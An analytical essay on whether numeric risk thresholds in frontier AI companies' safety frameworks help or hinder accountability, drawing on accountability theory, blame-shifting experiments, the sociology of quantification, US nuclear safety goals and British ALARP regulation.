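# Do numeric risk thresholds in frontier AI safety policies diffuse accountability?

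## What a numeric threshold is and what accountability requires

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Most frameworks contain thresholds, points at which the company promises to add safeguards, hold back a release or stop development. A few of those thresholds are numbers. Whether a number makes it easier or harder to hold somebody responsible depends partly on what it measures, but more on the rules the company has set for using it.

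The first framework appeared in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments got sixteen companies to sign the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. Each signatory promises, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), to name thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", to explain how it arrived at them, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model. A closing note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The text is much less detailed about accountability. Companies promise to assign "roles, responsibilities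 and sufficient resources", and they may decide what that means.

Most of the promises that came out of this commit a company to a predefined action if a model reaches a predefined level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these "if-then commitments".

### Compute, capability and risk

The "if" can refer to quite different quantities. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three, and one invented clause of each kind shows how far apart they are:

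- Compute threshold: "If training a model takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, we run our full set of danger tests."
- Capability threshold: "If a model completes more than half of our 40 network-intrusion tasks without human help, we restrict access to it."
- Risk threshold: "We do not release a model if, by our estimate, the release adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people."

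A company can count the operations needed for training before it begins, but the count is a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter. Capabilities are more closely tied to harm, and testers can measure them, though it takes effort. Risk is what everyone cares about, but estimating it requires knowing how many people would attempt an attack, how competent they are, what else they could use and how well society would respond, and nobody knows these things well. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, finds that capability thresholds are the most common kind for roughly this reason.

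Compute thresholds are always numeric, but capability and risk thresholds need not be. For example, "significantly helps a novice to make a known pathogen" is a capability threshold with no number in it. Setting a numeric risk threshold also requires choosing whether to limit the expected loss or to limit the likelihood of harm at different levels of severity. Multiplying the likelihood in the invented clause by the deaths gives an expected loss of 0.1 lives a year, the same as a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of a million deaths. Many people would tolerate one of these risks but not the other, so regulators who set limits on fatalities tend to fix several pairs of likelihood and severity instead of one expected value.

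For AI, Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first decide how much risk is too much, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and then work out the capability level at which risk would exceed the limit. The company would then use that capability level in day-to-day decisions. This is sensible given how bad the risk estimates are, but an outsider who sees only the capability threshold cannot tell how much risk the company has agreed to impose on everyone else.

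### What it takes to hold someone to account

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or an interest group. The consequences can be fines, a veto or a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose any, so long as the possibility is real.

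Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but his definition applies fairly easily to companies and even allows for obligations that an actor takes on voluntarily. It excludes transparency alone, which people often mistake for accountability. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the press release on the Seoul commitments, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised that the companies would provide "transparency and accountability". Publishing a framework provides some transparency, but accountability, by Bovens's definition, requires that somebody in particular can read the document, question the company about it and attach consequences to the answer.

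This idea is distinct from three related ones. Suppose a technician runs a safety test on an outdated version of a model. That version scores low, the company releases the current version, and a user does serious harm with it.

The technician is causally responsible in the ordinary sense that the harm would not have happened without the slip. *Designing Responsibility*, by the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017), adds a condition for moral responsibility, which is that the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse when it is deliberate or negligent, so the technician's moral responsibility depends largely on whether they should have checked. Legal liability may fall on the company, since a court can order it to pay no matter who inside it was at fault, and Thompson's *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004) warns against treating degrees of fault as shares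 of compensation. Accountability concerns who has to explain what happened. That could be the chief executive, who neither caused the slip nor knew of it, while the technician, possibly the most blameworthy person, may never face a forum.

### The problem of many hands

In a real company, far more than two people are involved. One team writes the policy, another designs the tests, a contractor recruits the participants, a committee reads the results, and an executive approves the launch. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is difficult to assign moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson argued that the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone, both distort what responsibility means. Thompson preferred to ask what each person caused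 and what they could have done differently, and to examine their excuses closely.

The excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" matters a great deal for AI companies. Thompson replies in the 2017 chapter that if the excuse clears one person, it clears each possible replacement in turn, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore amends the test of causation so that an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce it. Companies make a version of the excuse in clauses that let them relax safeguards when a competitor has already released something equally dangerous.

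Outsiders face a practical difficulty as well as a philosophical one. Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands: it can hold responsible the organisation as a whole, its head, any member, or each person in proportion to what they did. The last is the fairest but requires the most inside knowledge. Assigning blame after a disaster is also politically difficult. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of people and wrote 567 pages, but deliberately blamed no individual, in part because, as one of its chairs later admitted, naming culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson proposes assigning responsibility beforehand, by giving named people the job of overseeing how the organisation works, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect it.

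### Two answers about numbers

A company also sets a threshold in advance, which is the main argument for making it a number. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once the model exists and the launch date is close. A limit fixed in advance makes that harder to do.

A safety policy might say "no release if the model gives significant uplift" or "no release if measured uplift exceeds 2", where uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than without it. If a trial finds an uplift of 2.6, the company can argue under the first wording that this is not significant, and no outsider can show otherwise. Under the second, it has to withhold the model, break its commitment or rewrite the clause, and anyone can see which, provided it publishes the result. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Evaluating AI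 Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that putting an explicit tolerance on record makes a later weakening visible. Critics of the companies tend to agree. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of safety grades from an advocacy nonprofit, recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

A trial result of 1.9 supports the opposite answer. An executive with private doubts can now release the model and report that it passed, without anyone discussing who chose 2 rather than 1.5, or who chose the tasks and the participants. The executive can also use both of the excuses on Thompson's list, pleading ignorance because they relied on the evaluators, and mild compulsion because the policy permitted release at anything up to 2 and so gave no grounds for refusing. Thompson responds that officials who say "I had no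 choice" usually mean they did not choose the range of options, which leaves them answerable for what they picked within it. Here the clause forbids release above 2 but does not require release below it, though people in a hurry will be tempted to read it that way. The next section draws on the sociology of quantification to examine why numbers have this effect on people.

Koessler and colleagues concede that a fixed limit makes it harder to fudge what is acceptable but more tempting to fudge the estimate. They suggest that thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, which puts a person back in charge. But this also weakens accountability, because if 2.6 is only one consideration among several, releasing at 2.6 breaches nothing. That removes the visible failure that made numbers attractive. A strict rule exposes the breach, but it can hide the judgement that a looser rule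 exposes. A company could get most of both benefits by keeping the rule strict and making a named person sign for the decision whether the estimate is above or below the limit, but the signature requirement does not depend on having a number.

### Five questions for one clause

"No release if measured uplift exceeds 2" is short, precise and has no people in it. Anyone who wants to hold somebody to account for it needs to know:

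1. Who chose the number?
2. Who measures against it?
3. Who decides at the line?
4. Who may change it?
5. Who answers afterwards, and to whom?

The company might have reached the 2 by deciding to tolerate an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack and estimating that ten groups try each year, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of succeeding unaided. The yearly chance without the model would then be about 1 in 10,000. If the model multiplies each group's chance by *u*, the added risk is (*u* − 1) in 10,000, which reaches the most the company will tolerate at *u* = 2. With a hundred groups, the same tolerance gives a limit of 1.1. So the 2 depends on a moral judgement about how much danger to impose on strangers and a guess about how many groups will attempt an attack. Different people may well have supplied the judgement and the guess, and the clause shows neither. The Seoul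 signatories promised to explain how they decided on their thresholds, yet Stelling and colleagues found that none of twelve companies documented a process for setting its risk tolerance.

The word "measured" leaves open whether the company's own staff, a contractor or a government institute runs the trial. This matters because one participant can change the result of a small trial. In a trial where twenty novices have the model and twenty others have only the internet, suppose four of the unaided group complete the task. If nine of the aided group also complete it, uplift is 2.25 and the company must hold the model back. If only eight do, uplift is exactly 2, which does not exceed the threshold, and the company can release the model. Whoever chooses the sample size, the task and the pass mark therefore has a lot of power over the result. The clause also does not settle whether the company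 may run the trial again.

When a model reaches the threshold, someone still has to declare the trial valid, stop a launch that is already under way and absorb the commercial loss, even though "no release" looks automatic. The clause does not identify that person or anyone who could overrule them. Stelling and colleagues found the same gap in real frameworks, where it is often unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

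The wording also does not prevent the company from replacing the 2 with a 3 the week before launch. The change could be legitimate, since the 2 may have been based on a bad guess about the number of groups. The Seoul text lets companies revise their approach as long as they publish their reasons. If a company publishes none, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it corrected a mistake or weakened its commitment.

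If the company released at 2.4, it broke its promise, but the clause attaches no consequence to that. If it released at 1.8 and a catastrophe followed, it kept its promise, and it is unclear whether anybody owes an explanation. A forum would want to ask why the threshold was 2, why the company used that trial, and why it released with a result so close to the threshold, but the clause gives no forum the standing to ask.

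One possible answer to all five questions is "the company". *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) objects to roughly this arrangement, calling it "chilling" that Google alone decided how to set its threshold, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next. Such an arrangement diffuses responsibility inside the firm, where outsiders cannot trace it, rather than between organisations, since the public knows which firm to blame. It also makes the firm both actor and forum. The obvious fix is to hand some of the steps to outsiders, but this is awkward because Thompson requires an overseer to be independent of the organisation and also to know it intimately, and the people who know an AI company's tests best mostly work for it.

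## How numbers can shield or expose a decision-maker

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that public officials adopt strict rules of calculation mainly when powerful outsiders distrust them. Rounded Globe's *Ted's Numbers* calls the thesis "thoroughly counterintuitive" because it attributes the modern reliance on numbers to the weakness of state bureaucracies rather than their strength. Porter also wrote that "quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide", a criticism that could apply to an executive who releases a model at 1.9 and reports that it passed. But many of the officials in the book would have much preferred to use their own judgement openly, and their critics would not let them.

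### Dams, railways and a ratio of one

Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and harbours. According to his chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people outside the Corps usually accepted its figures on its authority alone early in the twentieth century, so it had little reason to standardise its methods. In the Flood Control Act of 1936, Congress made it policy to pay for flood works only if their benefits exceeded their costs. This set a numeric threshold, a benefit-cost ratio of 1, but the Corps still had a lot of say in what counted as a benefit. For example, a dam that cost $10 million and prevented $8 million of flood damage would fail the test. If the engineers added $3 million for boating on the new lake, the ratio would be 1.1 and the dam would pass.

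Around 1940, utility companies and railroads, which stood to lose business to public power and subsidised waterways, began to attack these calculations. Other federal agencies that built dams did the calculation differently, which was embarrassing, and in 1950 a committee of the agencies proposed common rules. The threshold stayed at 1 throughout, and the dispute was over how much freedom the engineers had to choose methods that would get a project past it.

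French state engineers made economic calculations too, but they kept more freedom to depart from them. According to Hagendijk's review of the book, Porter attributes this to their being an elite profession firmly integrated into a centralised state. Nineteenth-century British actuaries likewise fended off pressure to spell out the criteria behind their decisions, while twentieth-century American accountants could not. According to *In Numbers We Trust*, another review, in Issues in Science and Technology, Porter found that even high-energy physicists judge one another's claims largely by knowing who is reliable.

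Porter told Florin in *The Greatest Number* that the authority to deviate from the rules is a form of power, but that accountants and public engineers often lacked the credibility to use it. They had to produce a figure that any two experts would agree on. This requirement protects an official, because a disappointed town cannot complain of favouritism, and it also stops the official from doing favours. Both effects depend on others being able to repeat the calculation.

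An AI company is in some ways closer to the French engineers than to the Corps. It has expertise that few outsiders can match, it controls the data, and it doesn't need a legislature to approve its spending. On Porter's account, such a company would prefer descriptive thresholds. If it volunteered a number, it would leave the method of measurement loose until someone with both skill and power challenged that number. An insurer, a rival or a government testing institute might play the role that the railroads played. The popularity of capability thresholds fits this prediction, but the difficulty of estimating risk explains their popularity at least as well.

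### What a company might do with its own number

*The Audit Society* (1997), a book mostly about Britain by the accounting professor Michael Power, argues that auditors often cannot inspect an organisation's work directly, so they inspect its systems for controlling the work. Organisations then rearrange themselves to be easy to audit. An auditor of the clause "no release if measured uplift exceeds 2" can confirm that the company ran the trial, recorded the ratio and got the right signatures. It is much harder to judge whether forty novices in a laboratory tell us anything about terrorists, and the company has little reason to invite that question. On Power's account, a company that writes and enforces its own threshold will gradually come to prioritise what it can document, even when other things matter more.

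Power's pamphlet *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) argues that organisations increasingly manage a secondary risk, the damage to their own reputation if something goes wrong. This could give an executive a motive to choose a number that will look defensible at an inquiry. A round number that competitors also use would be easy to defend, regardless of how much danger it allows.

*Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, is about the work of putting unlike things on one scale, which happens before anyone has a number to check. Suppose a trial covers five steps in making a weapon, and the model gives no help with four of them (an uplift of 1) but multiplies success at the fifth by 5.5. The average uplift is 1.9, so the model passes. If the fifth step is the one that has always stopped amateurs, the average hides the most important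 result. Espeland and Stevens would expect people at the company to argue about whether 1.9 is accurate and to forget that somebody chose to average the steps.

Some people reject the common scale. Espeland studied the Yavapai of Arizona, whose land a proposed dam threatened to flood. They objected to planners treating the land as something that could be traded against money. People who never agreed to bear a risk from AI might likewise object to any number for tolerable deaths. But a common scale also helps critics, who can compare two companies' limits only if both use the same units.

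In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood sorted the ways officials avoid blame into three kinds. Presentational strategies change how the public sees an event, agency strategies change who holds the responsibility, and policy strategies change what the organisation does, for example by following a protocol so that nobody has to use discretion. A company can use one threshold for all three. It can announce that the model was "below the threshold", hire a contractor to run the trial, and adopt a rule that makes the decision look automatic. Hood's account suggests checking whether executives put their own names to successful launches but cite the policy after harmful ones, as they would if they were avoiding blame.

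Porter's history suggests that outside critics would force a company to measure more strictly, whereas Power gives reasons to expect that outside scrutiny would produce neater paperwork. The difference probably depends on who the critics are. The railroads wanted the Corps's projects to fail and had money at stake, but an organisation usually pays its own auditor. An AI company that commissions a friendly review of its threshold should therefore expect neater paperwork.

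### Handing an unfair choice to someone else

Laboratory experiments can test whether people escape blame by handing over a decision. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four with 20 points to divide, each point worth about $2.40. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave 9 each to A and B and 1 each to the two receivers. In some versions, A could instead hand the choice to B, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one receiver could spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

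When A chose the unfair split directly, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated the choice to B and B chose the unfair split, they took only 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. Players seem to have anticipated this, since 17% of them delegated when receivers could not punish and 56% did when receivers could. Delegating was also A's most profitable choice.

In another version, A could hand the choice to a computerised die, which everyone knew would pick the unfair split 40% of the time. Receivers took 2.98 points from A after an unfair roll and 4.64 when A chose the unfair split directly. Delegating to the die therefore reduced the punishment by about 36%, compared with about 69% for delegating to a person.

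Bartling and Fischbacher propose a formula for responsibility that helps explain why delegating shifts blame. They start with how likely a receiver thought the unfair split was before anyone moved, and blame each player in proportion to how much that player's move raised the probability. In the version with player B, 17% of A players chose the unfair split, 56% delegated, and 40% of the B players who got the choice were unfair. A receiver who knew these rates would start from 0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40, or about 0.39. Delegating raises that to 0.40, and B's unfair choice raises it from 0.40 to 1. That makes A responsible for about 2% of the result and B for 98%. The real receivers blamed A more than this, aiming a quarter of their punishment at A. Still, an executive could appear to have done almost nothing by handing a decision to a committee that everyone expects to behave much as the executive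 would.

A numeric threshold is more like the die than like player B, since nobody can punish a number. It should deflect less blame than the die, because A could not influence the roll, whereas a company picks both the limit and the trial. This holds only if the public can see what the company did. Bartling and Fischbacher cite an experiment by Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) in which chance sometimes imposed a bad split and recipients could not tell when it had. Players tended to use this uncertainty as cover for choosing a bad split themselves. A company that reports a pass without the details of the trial leaves readers in much the same position as those recipients.

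If this is right, the number protects an executive only moderately, and the outside evaluator protects them more. The evaluator may offer this protection even without real power. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013), the intermediary could choose only between two unfair splits. Receivers still punished the intermediary more, and the first player less, than when the first player chose directly. A contractor that measures uplift against a limit it considers far too high could end up in the same position as the intermediary.

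Delegation can also change how much harm people do. Bartling and Fischbacher report that Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) found more unfair outcomes when players could act through an agent, apparently because neither the player nor the agent felt fully responsible.

Blame-shifting sometimes backfires. In Garofalo's *Shifting Blame*, receivers punished both the decision-maker and a spokesperson more heavily when the spokesperson delivered the bad news and blame could be shifted. Tone seems to have been the reason. Spokespersons tended to express regret, which receivers saw as an attempt at evasion, while decision-makers more often appealed to rational need. This finding offers little reassurance about thresholds, since "the model scored below our limit" is also an appeal to rational need.

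### When having to answer improves judgement

Expecting to face questions can also improve people's decisions, but less reliably than one might hope. *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education* (Gill, Lerner and Meosky, 2017) lists four things that make people feel accountable, which the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock identified in a 1999 review of the research: somebody is watching, others can trace the action to them, they will have to give reasons, and consequences depend on how well they do. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes some experiments in which accountability made people's probability estimates better calibrated and others in which it made them put more money into failing investments.

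Tetlock told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people know before they decide that they will answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, and when they are not under pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

An AI company's threshold fits this description badly. The staff who run the trial know that their executives want to launch. Publishing the limit also gives the company a past statement to defend, which is what makes the number useful as a commitment. The remedy would be for an outside reviewer with no known opinion of the model to question the staff before the launch decision. A passing score may tempt the company to skip those questions.

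Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2002, American schools that repeatedly missed their states' proficiency targets could lose their staff or be closed. Gill and colleagues observe that this system relied on identifying and evaluating schools and neglected to ask them for the reasons behind their actions. Many schools narrowed their teaching to reading and maths and spent more time preparing for the tests, and some teachers cheated. Yet most field studies also suggest real gains in at least some schools, grades and subjects. Numeric targets can therefore change what people do as well as what they report, but in this case the government was prepared to punish schools that missed them.

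Researchers have also compared holding people accountable for how they decide (process) with holding them accountable for the result (outcome). The laboratory evidence mostly favours process accountability, but Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, doubt that this carries over to organisations. Laboratory participants usually did not know what their judges regarded as a good procedure, so they had to think hard and prepare for any objection. Employees generally do know, and can simply conform. A rule such as "Run the trial and check that the ratio is no more than 2" gives them a very clear procedure to conform to.

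In a much larger experiment, forecasts were more accurate when people answered for outcomes than for process. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, followed 1,850 people for ten months as they forecast world events such as missile tests and the spread of Ebola. Some answered for their accuracy (outcome accountability), some for the quality of their reasoning (process accountability) and some for both. The pooled forecasts had Brier scores of 0.28 under outcome accountability, 0.30 under the mixture and 0.33 under process accountability. Brier scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2, and an even guess on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Forecasters who answered for nothing scored 0.41, though they were not well matched with the others. The one clear advantage of process accountability was that people wrote explanations that helped others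 forecast better.

Those forecasters learned the outcomes of about three of their questions every month, but catastrophes are too rare to give companies that kind of feedback. A company that runs a 1-in-100 risk of disaster with each release has about a 90% chance of getting through ten releases safely. If it does, its record will look the same as that of a company running a 1-in-10,000 risk, and nobody can wait for enough outcomes to tell the two apart. A company could instead publish forecasts that can be checked, such as how a model will score in an outside trial or how often users will get around its safeguards in the first three months, and let others grade them.

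A company produces its own uplift ratio, though the ratio can be mistaken for an outcome because it is a number reported at the end of an evaluation. Tetlock and Mellers describe how managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, whose bonuses depended on earnings rising every year, changed the timing of shipments and paid for services before receiving them. Reported earnings rose steadily, at a cost to the firm as a whole. AI evaluators who are accountable for keeping the ratio under 2 have similar options, such as choosing a harder task or less skilled participants.

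### From students and dam-builders to AI companies

None of the experiments above involved an AI company or a catastrophic risk. In Porter's history, numbers worked as a restraint because the railroads could challenge them and Congress could refuse to pay. If no opponent can redo an AI company's measurements and penalize it, that history gives little reason to expect a number to restrain the company.

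The delegation games involved small stakes and certain harm, whereas an AI company imposes a small chance of a huge harm on people who may never learn how it made the decision. Receivers also saw every move, so blame probably shifts more easily in real life than in the games. When Bartling and Fischbacher had people play ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and receivers did not learn to punish it more. But the groups changed every round, so nobody could acquire a reputation, whereas AI companies have reputations and are covered by journalists who remember their past conduct.

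Finally, the games measure only punishment. Bovens's definition of accountability also requires an explanation to somebody who can ask questions, and receivers in the games could not ask any.

The research on judgement is large, and Aleksovska (2019) counted 266 experiments on accountability published up to 2016. It is less varied than its size might lead readers to expect, because Tetlock had a hand in much of the work on process and outcome described above. Few studies have used working managers. *Do the Right Thing* (Brown 1999) simulated a meeting with advertising agency staff and found that accountability could lead them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. An evaluator who reports to the executive in charge of a launch may do the same.

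In *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, Samadi (2026) compares several companies' AI frameworks and argues that they make judgement reviewable, for instance by presenting the remaining risk to an authorised decision-maker. Because the study examines documents rather than behaviour, it can show to whom a company assigns a decision on paper, but not whether that person chose differently or took more of the blame as a result.

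Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply. They could tell members of the public about a release that went wrong and ask whom they blame, varying whether the policy's threshold was "significant uplift" or "uplift above 2" and whether staff or a contractor ran the trial. To study evaluators, they could borrow the design of *Accountable for What?*, which compares civil servants held accountable for following specific rules with others held accountable for meeting looser standards.

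### What to look for

The companies' own conduct also provides evidence, if one knows beforehand what would count for each side.

| Step | If the number holds people to account | If the number shields them |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | The company names who set the limit and shows how it follows from a tolerated level of harm | It gives no derivation, or cites its competitors' limits |
| Measuring | People who gain nothing from a pass can repeat the trial | Staff redesign or rerun trials only after bad results |
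| Deciding | A named person gives reasons for releasing a model that passed | The company offers the score as its whole reason |
| Changing | It revises the limit between launches, sometimes downwards | It raises the limit when a model is about to exceed it |
| Answering | Executives explain a harm even though the model had passed | They point to the policy or the evaluator |

A company can easily name a person or publish a derivation, and Power would expect it to do both for show. Giving up a launch it badly wanted because a model scored 2.1 would be a much more telling sign.

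Results that bunch just below the limit can also suggest that someone steered them. If twelve trials land very close to a limit of 2 and nobody has steered them, they should fall on either side about equally often, and the chance that at least eleven fall below is 13 in 4,096, or 0.3%. A company could also produce this pattern innocently, by weakening a model's dangerous skills until it passes. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to see every trial the company ran, including those it discarded.

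## How safety regulators set acceptable-risk numbers

For decades, regulators of nuclear plants, chemical works and aircraft have set numeric limits on the risk of death. These limits, called risk acceptance criteria, range from one in a thousand per year to one in a billion per flight-hour. Accountability depends less on the size of the number than on what a company must still do once its estimated risk falls below it, and on who must explain the remaining risk.

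### The American nuclear safety goals

In 1954 Congress asked the Atomic Energy Commission to ensure "adequate protection" of the public from reactors, and left the commission to decide what that meant. The commission's engineers imagined severe accidents and required several layers of defence against them, but did not estimate how likely the accidents were. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took up the question of how safe reactors needed to be.

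The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), an official history, describes seven years of drafting. An advisory committee proposed trial figures in 1980 and explained where some of them came from. For example, it set the ceiling for delayed cancer deaths at 10 for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours because pollution from a coal plant producing that much power would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people. The NRC then held two workshops, invited public comment, tried out a revised version for two years and adopted the final policy in August 1986. Chairman Lando Zech signed the policy and three other commissioners concurred, two of them adding separate views, so the public could tell who was responsible for the figures.

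The policy contains two main numbers. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the average person's existing risk of accidental death within a mile of the plant, and no more than 0.1% to the existing risk of fatal cancer among people within ten miles. Industry guidance converts these into yearly risks of 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million, respectively. The NRC thought an increase of 0.1% was too small to cause special concern among people near a plant, but added that a larger increase would not necessarily be significant. The figure therefore reflects a judgement about what should reassure people nearby, and the NRC did not claim that a reactor becomes dangerous above it.

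The distances matter as much as the percentage. The 1983 draft averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, an area 25 times that of a ten-mile circle. If people lived evenly across the larger circle and all the radiation fell within ten miles, a plant's average risk would be 25 times lower under the draft than if it were averaged over ten miles. The NRC kept the 0.1% but switched to ten miles because most of the significant exposure would occur within that distance.

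Engineers also wanted a measure that was easier to estimate than deaths. The best-known figure in American reactor safety is a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 per year of severe damage to a reactor's core. A fleet of 100 reactors at that level would average one such accident a century. The NRC included a version of this figure in the 1983 draft, left it out in 1986, and brought it back in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" that its staff were not to impose as a requirement.

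The 1986 policy also proposed, as another subsidiary figure, that the chance of a large release of radioactivity should be less than one in a million per reactor per year, but it did not define a large release. The staff worked on a definition for years. They found that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the two main goals, and in 1993 the commissioners let them stop. The NRC has not amended the policy since 1986, so it still contains a precise limit on an undefined event. An AI company that promises to keep "catastrophic misuse" below some probability could easily end up in the same position.

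In 1990 the commissioners wrote that they had not turned the goals into licence limits because the uncertainties in risk estimates were too large. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry, reports that analysts first calculated that the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee was about 13 times as likely to have an accident as Sequoyah, a plant with the same design and owner. After some recalculation the ratio fell to two. A licensing decision based on these estimates would have depended largely on who did the calculation. NRC staff therefore describe the policy as "not a regulation", although it influenced how the agency decides which new safety measures to require.

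The operator of a plant that complies with the regulations and meets the goals has little more to justify. Under the 1982 proposal, the NRC would have kept comparing the costs and benefits of reducing risk below the numerical guidelines. The 1983 version ended that analysis once a plant met all the objectives, and the final policy dropped the cost-benefit criterion. To order an improvement beyond adequate protection, the NRC must show that the gain in safety is substantial and justifies the cost. Reducing the yearly chance of core damage by at least 1 in 10,000 clearly counts as substantial, but a reduction that large is impossible at a plant where the chance is already below 1 in 10,000. The regulator must therefore justify any further improvement, and this becomes harder as the plant's estimated risk falls.

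The goals also cover only deaths, not contaminated land or abandoned towns. The 2011 Fukushima accident drove well over 100,000 people from their homes, but radiation killed few people, if any, so the accident would seem minor if measured by radiation deaths alone. Afterwards, the advisory committee supported exploring changes to how the NRC treats economic damage, but the commissioners chose to update their guidance on cost-benefit analysis instead.

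A new licensing route for nuclear reactors lets applicants propose their own risk metrics and performance objectives, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) adds that the metrics must be "acceptable to the NRC". This resembles an AI company choosing its own threshold, except that the NRC can reject the applicant's choice.

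### Britain's limits and the duty below them

British law puts the burden on the operator to justify omitting a precaution. In a leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner named Edwards had died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed on him. The National Coal Board argued that it could not afford to prop up every roadway in every mine. The Court of Appeal held that an owner who claims a precaution was not "reasonably practicable" must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and escapes liability only by showing that these were grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Board had not shown this for the roadway that collapsed.

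Parliament built the same idea into the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. An employer must reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable and, if prosecuted, must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Engineers call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

After a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, its inspector recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish its view of tolerable risk. The HSE did so for nuclear power in 1988 and revised the document in 1992. It extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), after a consultation that drew over 150 responses. The HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers. For members of the public, the limit is 1 in 10,000, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable",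 as Koessler and colleagues note of the nuclear version. Under the HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical hazards, risks between the unacceptable and broadly acceptable levels are tolerable only when they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 20 of the 400 people who live nearby. Each resident's risk is 1 in 200,000 a year, which is twenty times below the upper limit and five times above the broadly acceptable level. A new shut-off system would prevent nine in ten of these explosions over the plant's remaining 30 years. On average it would save

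20 × 0.0001 × 0.9 × 30 = 0.054 lives.

If the plant's owner values a life at £2 million, the benefit is £108,000. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the owner could reject any system that cost more than that. Under ALARP, the owner can reject a system only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so the owner multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor before comparing the two. The owner must then install the system unless it costs more than £1.08 million with a factor of 10, or £216,000 with a factor of 2.

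If the system costs £600,000, the decision depends on whether the factor should be above or below about 5.6. The courts have never set a factor. The HSE suggested to the Sizewell inquiry a factor of up to 3 for workers and one that rises from 2 to 10 for the public as the risk increases. A determined owner can exploit this by arguing for a low factor or by estimating that the system would prevent only half the explosions. But the owner has to write the argument down and defend it to an inspector, and possibly to a judge, even though the plant is well under the limit.

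Companies often rely on the limits more than the HSE intended. Brightmine's *R2P2* explains that the HSE published its criteria to show how it reaches its own decisions, rather than to tell companies what to do. Companies widely use them anyway, and some safety consultants are critical of the results, as in Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues' *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. Treating the upper limit as a target is tempting because comparing two numbers takes much less work than looking for further precautions. The HSE's own nuclear document, available from the present nuclear regulator, ONR, also warns that exactly the same limits do not suit every industry.

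The most useful feature of ALARP for AI may be that it does not require a reliable risk estimate. According to the European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, the three regions apply to risks "whether or not they are quantifiable". When nobody can calculate the risk, inspectors first check whether the company has followed established good practice. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* describes the fuller demonstrations that inspectors should expect when good practice does not yet exist or a disaster is possible, both of which are true of frontier AI.

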